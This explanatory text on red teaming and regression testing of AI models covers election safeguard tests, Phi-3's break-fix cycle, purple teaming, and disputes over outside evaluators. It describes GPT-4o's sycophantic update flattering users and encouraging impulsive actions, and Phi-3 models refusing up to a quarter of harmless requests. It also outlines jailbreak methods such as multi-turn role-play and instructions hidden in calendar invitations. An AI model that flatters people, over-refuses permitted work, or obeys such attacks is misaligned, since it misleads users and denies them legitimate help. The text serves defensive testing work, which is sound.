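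The specialists found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements. Anthropic and its partners then agreed on about ten remedies. Some changed the model or its standing instructions, and others changed the product around it, for example by adding a banner that directed American users to an independent voting guide. Anthropic also rewrote parts of its usage policy.

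To measure the effect, Anthropic gave a language model some of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more, producing a test of over 700 questions about elections in the European Union. Staff read a random sample of 64 and judged 89 per cent relevant. If the sample was typical, nearly 80 of the 700 questions were irrelevant. Anthropic says the large number of questions compensates for this, but it does so only partly, because adding questions reduces random variation without reducing the share that are irrelevant.

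The company used the test to check two of the remedies:

- **A stated cutoff date.** Anthropic added a sentence to Claude's standing instructions saying that its knowledge ended in August 2023. It compared Claude 3 Opus with and without the instructions, and also tested the older Claude 2. It reports a 47.2 per cent improvement in how the model referred to its cutoff date.
- **Referrals to official sources.** Anthropic rewarded the model during training for sending people to authoritative sources. It reports a 10.4 per cent improvement from Claude 2, which hadn't had this training, to Claude 3 Opus, which had.

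The first comparison is better designed. Testing one model with and without its instructions can isolate their effect, just as Google tests a changed Workspace defence by switching it on and off. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus differ in many ways besides the referral training, so the second figure doesn't measure how much that training helped.

Anthropic kept the approach after the 2024 elections but changed the tests. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 per cent). In a harder test that simulated long conversations with people running an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 90 per cent.

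Anthropic also returned to the problem of outdated answers. By 2026 Claude could search the web, so the company tested whether it did so when asked about the US midterm elections. Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 per cent of the time. The original finding had by then led to two different fixes, each with its own test.

### Making a regression test work

A regression test is useful only if someone can repeat it, so the team has to save everything the model received, including earlier messages, attached documents and the product's standing instructions. The team also needs a written description of the right behaviour and a rule for scoring the model's answer. Otherwise, a new employee who reruns the test may not know whether the answer is a failure.

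Randomness causes a further problem. Suppose a company has 500 saved attacks and runs each one 20 times on every new version. After earlier repairs, each attack still succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a rate the company has accepted. Then an update breaks one repair, and that attack's success rate rises to 20 per cent. The company must choose how many successes should trigger an alarm.

| Successes in 20 tries that trigger an alarm | Expected false alarms if none of the 500 attacks has changed | Chance of noticing the broken repair |
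|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 91 | 99% |
| 2 or more | 8 | 93% |
| 3 or more | 0.5 | 79% |

The strictest rule catches nearly every returning failure, but it also flags about 91 attacks that haven't changed, which engineers would have to investigate. If that happens at every release, they will soon start ignoring the alarms. A sensible compromise is to apply the strictest rule first and then run each flagged attack another 300 times. An unchanged attack should succeed about three times and the returning failure about 60, so the two are easy to tell apart.

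Teams also need to save harmless requests, because a model can pass every saved attack by refusing to answer anything. Anthropic's pairing of 300 harmful prompts with 300 legitimate ones guards against this. Teams need to keep adding harder cases too, because a test on which the current model scores 100 per cent can reveal a decline but not an improvement.

Lee and Kahng built a system that adds tests as part of fixing a model's mistakes. When the model gives a wrong answer, the user explains why it is wrong. The system writes three similar cases to check whether the explanation also applies to them, and suggests a change to the model's instructions. It then reruns all the saved cases and shows the old and new answers side by side.

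In a simulation with invented rules for moderating online comments, one round of this process raised the model's accuracy on 20 real comments from 40 to 50 per cent. A simpler version without the explanation and the similar cases reached 43 per cent. This supports the worry that fixing only the reported example will leave similar cases broken. Repeating the process helped less each time. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in the first round and by about 7 more over the next six.

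Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists also wrote moderation instructions with the full system and with a plain editor. The instructions written with the full system matched the participants' own judgements better, with an average F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.56. Both tools had a saved set of tests, but only the full system had AI help with writing cases and revising instructions, so the improvement may come more from that help than from the growing set of tests. Moderating comments is also easier to study than resisting an attacker, who will look for whatever the saved tests leave out.

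### Tools and guidance for the build process

Software companies commonly run tests automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, and can block the change if a test fails. AI developers can do the same with saved attacks, running them automatically whenever they switch to a new model, rewrite an instruction or add a tool. They would then see the results the same day instead of in a report months later.

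In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find and fix weaknesses in AI systems during development. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to keep records of tests and changes for customers who have to account for them. It also promised to continue Promptfoo's open-source project. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions.

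This should help customers who would otherwise not test at all. But a company building agents on OpenAI's platform may then be checking them with a tool that OpenAI owns. Even if the tool is excellent, OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, so a cautious customer would want a second opinion.

Teams that use other tools can follow OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026. OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the parts that an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence (keeping access after the first break-in), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It also stresses reproducible findings and close work with the people who defend the system.

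Making remediation a phase of the exercise is a good choice because it discourages a team from treating the report as the end of its job. But a manual can't give testers the authority to make anyone fix the problems they find.

### The break-fix cycle behind Phi-3

Microsoft's Phi-3 models, released in April 2024, are an early documented case of red teaming as a regular part of training. They are small language models, and the smallest can run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a cycle with five stages:

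1. Staff assembled training examples, some of which they wrote in response to the red team's reports.
2. They trained the models on these examples mixed with ordinary ones.
3. They ran safety benchmarks and other evaluations to choose which versions to send to the red team.
4. The red team attacked those versions.
5. Staff used the results to identify weaknesses for the next round of training.

Microsoft repeated the cycle several times, though the paper doesn't give the exact number. The red team played two kinds of user. One simply asked for harmful content, while the other used well-known jailbreaks or gradually steered the conversation towards a forbidden subject. PyRIT automated much of this, and people checked its scores.

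Afterwards, Microsoft tested the models on prompts the red team had used. On average, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content than versions without the safety training. This is a large improvement, but because the comparison was with models that had been through no rounds, it doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. A single round might have achieved much of the reduction. According to the paper, repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than one round of training typically can, but a figure for each round would have been better evidence. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the result is probably better evidence about known problems than about attacks nobody had tried.

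The finished models also refused many harmless requests. Microsoft measured this with XSTest, a public set of 200 requests that most models should refuse and 250 that they should answer.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Microsoft's earlier model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
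| Llama 3 8B, from Meta | 81.5% | 2.4% |

The paper describes this as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 3's results suggest that the trade-off can be much milder, since it refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and about a fifth as many harmless ones. A break-fix cycle that rewards developers only for removing harmful answers can make a model refuse too much, so developers also need to test whether a fix makes the model refuse harmless requests.

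Some weaknesses also remained in the next generation of models. Phi-3.5's resistance to common jailbreaks carried over from English to other languages, but testers could still use role-play over several messages to get one of its models, Phi-3.5-MoE, to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested.

### What purple teaming adds

In a break-fix cycle, the red team can hand over its report and wait for the next version. In purple teaming, the attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together. The tester shows the engineer how an attack works, the engineer drafts a fix, and the tester tries to get around it while both still remember the details.

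Testers and engineers could save a good deal of time by working side by side. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, and the engineer blocks the phrase the tester used. If they work in separate teams, the tester might discover weeks later, after the company has announced the repair, that a different phrase gets past the block. If they work together, the tester could find this out in a minute, and the engineer would know to look for a better solution.

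Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend purple teaming because a repair may introduce new risks. They argue that continual attack and defence may raise an attacker's costs more than a single round of red teaming. They don't compare purple teaming with repeated break-fix cycles, which would be the fairer comparison.

In 2024, Anthropic described using one model to write attacks and then training another to resist them, in repeated rounds. The experiments with PIPETTE suggest that the quality of such training depends on the range of techniques in the attacks, so the defending model will learn little if the attacks keep repeating one technique.

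### When a product team declines to act

At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and product teams repair them. This division of work served the company well with the video-processing application. The product team replaced the outdated component, which removed the known flaw. It also put the replacement in an isolated environment that couldn't reach the company's network, which would limit the damage from any future flaw.

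A product team may also decline to fix a problem because it thinks the attack is too unlikely, the fix too expensive or the launch date too close, and sometimes it will be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe what happens when a team declines. If the red team can only advise, the company accepts the risk of any problem left unfixed, perhaps without anyone senior knowing. A company could require a named manager to accept the risk in writing and set a date for reviewing the decision. It could let the red team appeal to someone outside the product team, or hold a release until certain kinds of problems are fixed.

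OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company overrode its testers' doubts and released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers weren't a red team, and none had explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been studying related issues. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the positive results, and it decided to launch the update.

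OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. It later wrote that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

The company then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user statistics look good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

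One failure doesn't prove that companies should always obey their testers. OpenAI described this launch because it went wrong, and there may have been others in which testers felt uneasy and nothing happened. But listening would have taken little extra work. A few more days of testing aimed at the testers' complaint might have turned a vague feeling into a measurable finding.

### Should testers be close to the developers or independent of them?

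Testers who work inside a development team can influence a product while it is still easy to change. Suppose engineers are meeting to decide whether an assistant may send emails without asking. A tester who objects there adds half an hour of argument, but the same objection after launch might mean redesigning the feature and disappointing customers. Embedded testers also know which fixes have failed before, and they can often find out why an attack worked instead of guessing from the outside.

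Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes what the company shared with government testers. It gave them details of how its safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, the exact requests it prohibited and the scores its classifiers gave their attacks. Anthropic says this let the testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly.

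Embedded testers work for people who want to release the product, which can sway the judgment of even honest testers. A tester who helped design a repair will want to believe that it works, and one who has delayed two launches may hesitate to delay a third. Close colleagues also come to share assumptions. In the Phi-3 project, the red team worked separately from the training team and chose its categories of harm from Microsoft's general standard, so these didn't necessarily match the categories in the training data. This made the testers more likely to find something the trainers hadn't thought about.

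Outsiders have less stake in a launch, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people who get early access to a model may gain an advantage in their research or business. Outside testers who want another invitation also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which promises laboratories money with no conditions on the results, only partly addresses this concern.

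METR was unusually open about the problem when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it valued that use at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR wrote that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

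OpenAI's planned remedies were also outside the scope of METR's investigation, so METR could establish what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. Investigators would need deep access, and a full investigation could take weeks or months.

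A partial solution is to separate finding problems from deciding whether they should stop a release. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, conclude that red teaming must be combined with "externally specified thresholds" and with accountability for the risks it discovers. For example, an outside body might bar a company from releasing a model if specialists can find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in less than 40 hours. The company's own staff could still do much of the testing, but they would no longer have to persuade the company to delay a launch, because the consequence of the result would already be settled.

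Someone would still have to check that the company tested honestly, since a team that wants to pass can assign weak attackers or stop early. A threshold also works only for dangers that someone knows how to measure. It would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Problems of that kind require testers who know the product well and managers who listen to them. The best arrangement would therefore use embedded testers to find and fix failures, and outsiders to set limits for the most serious risks and verify the results.

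### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how difficult it can be to work between a company and its outside evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what they had done.

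The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of the way he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

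Outsiders can't tell from the published facts who is right, because they don't know what the researchers shared or what the rules allowed. An employee who mishandles a company's legitimate secrets may deserve dismissal even if the recipient is a safety evaluator, but a company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee whose openness was inconvenient.

The dispute matters for integration because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. Employees who think a frank answer could get them fired will say less, and the evaluators may miss a problem or misunderstand a fix. A written agreement on what employees may share, made before an investigation begins, would protect both the company's secrets and the people answering questions. Both sides could also refer to it if they later disagreed about whether someone had broken the rules.
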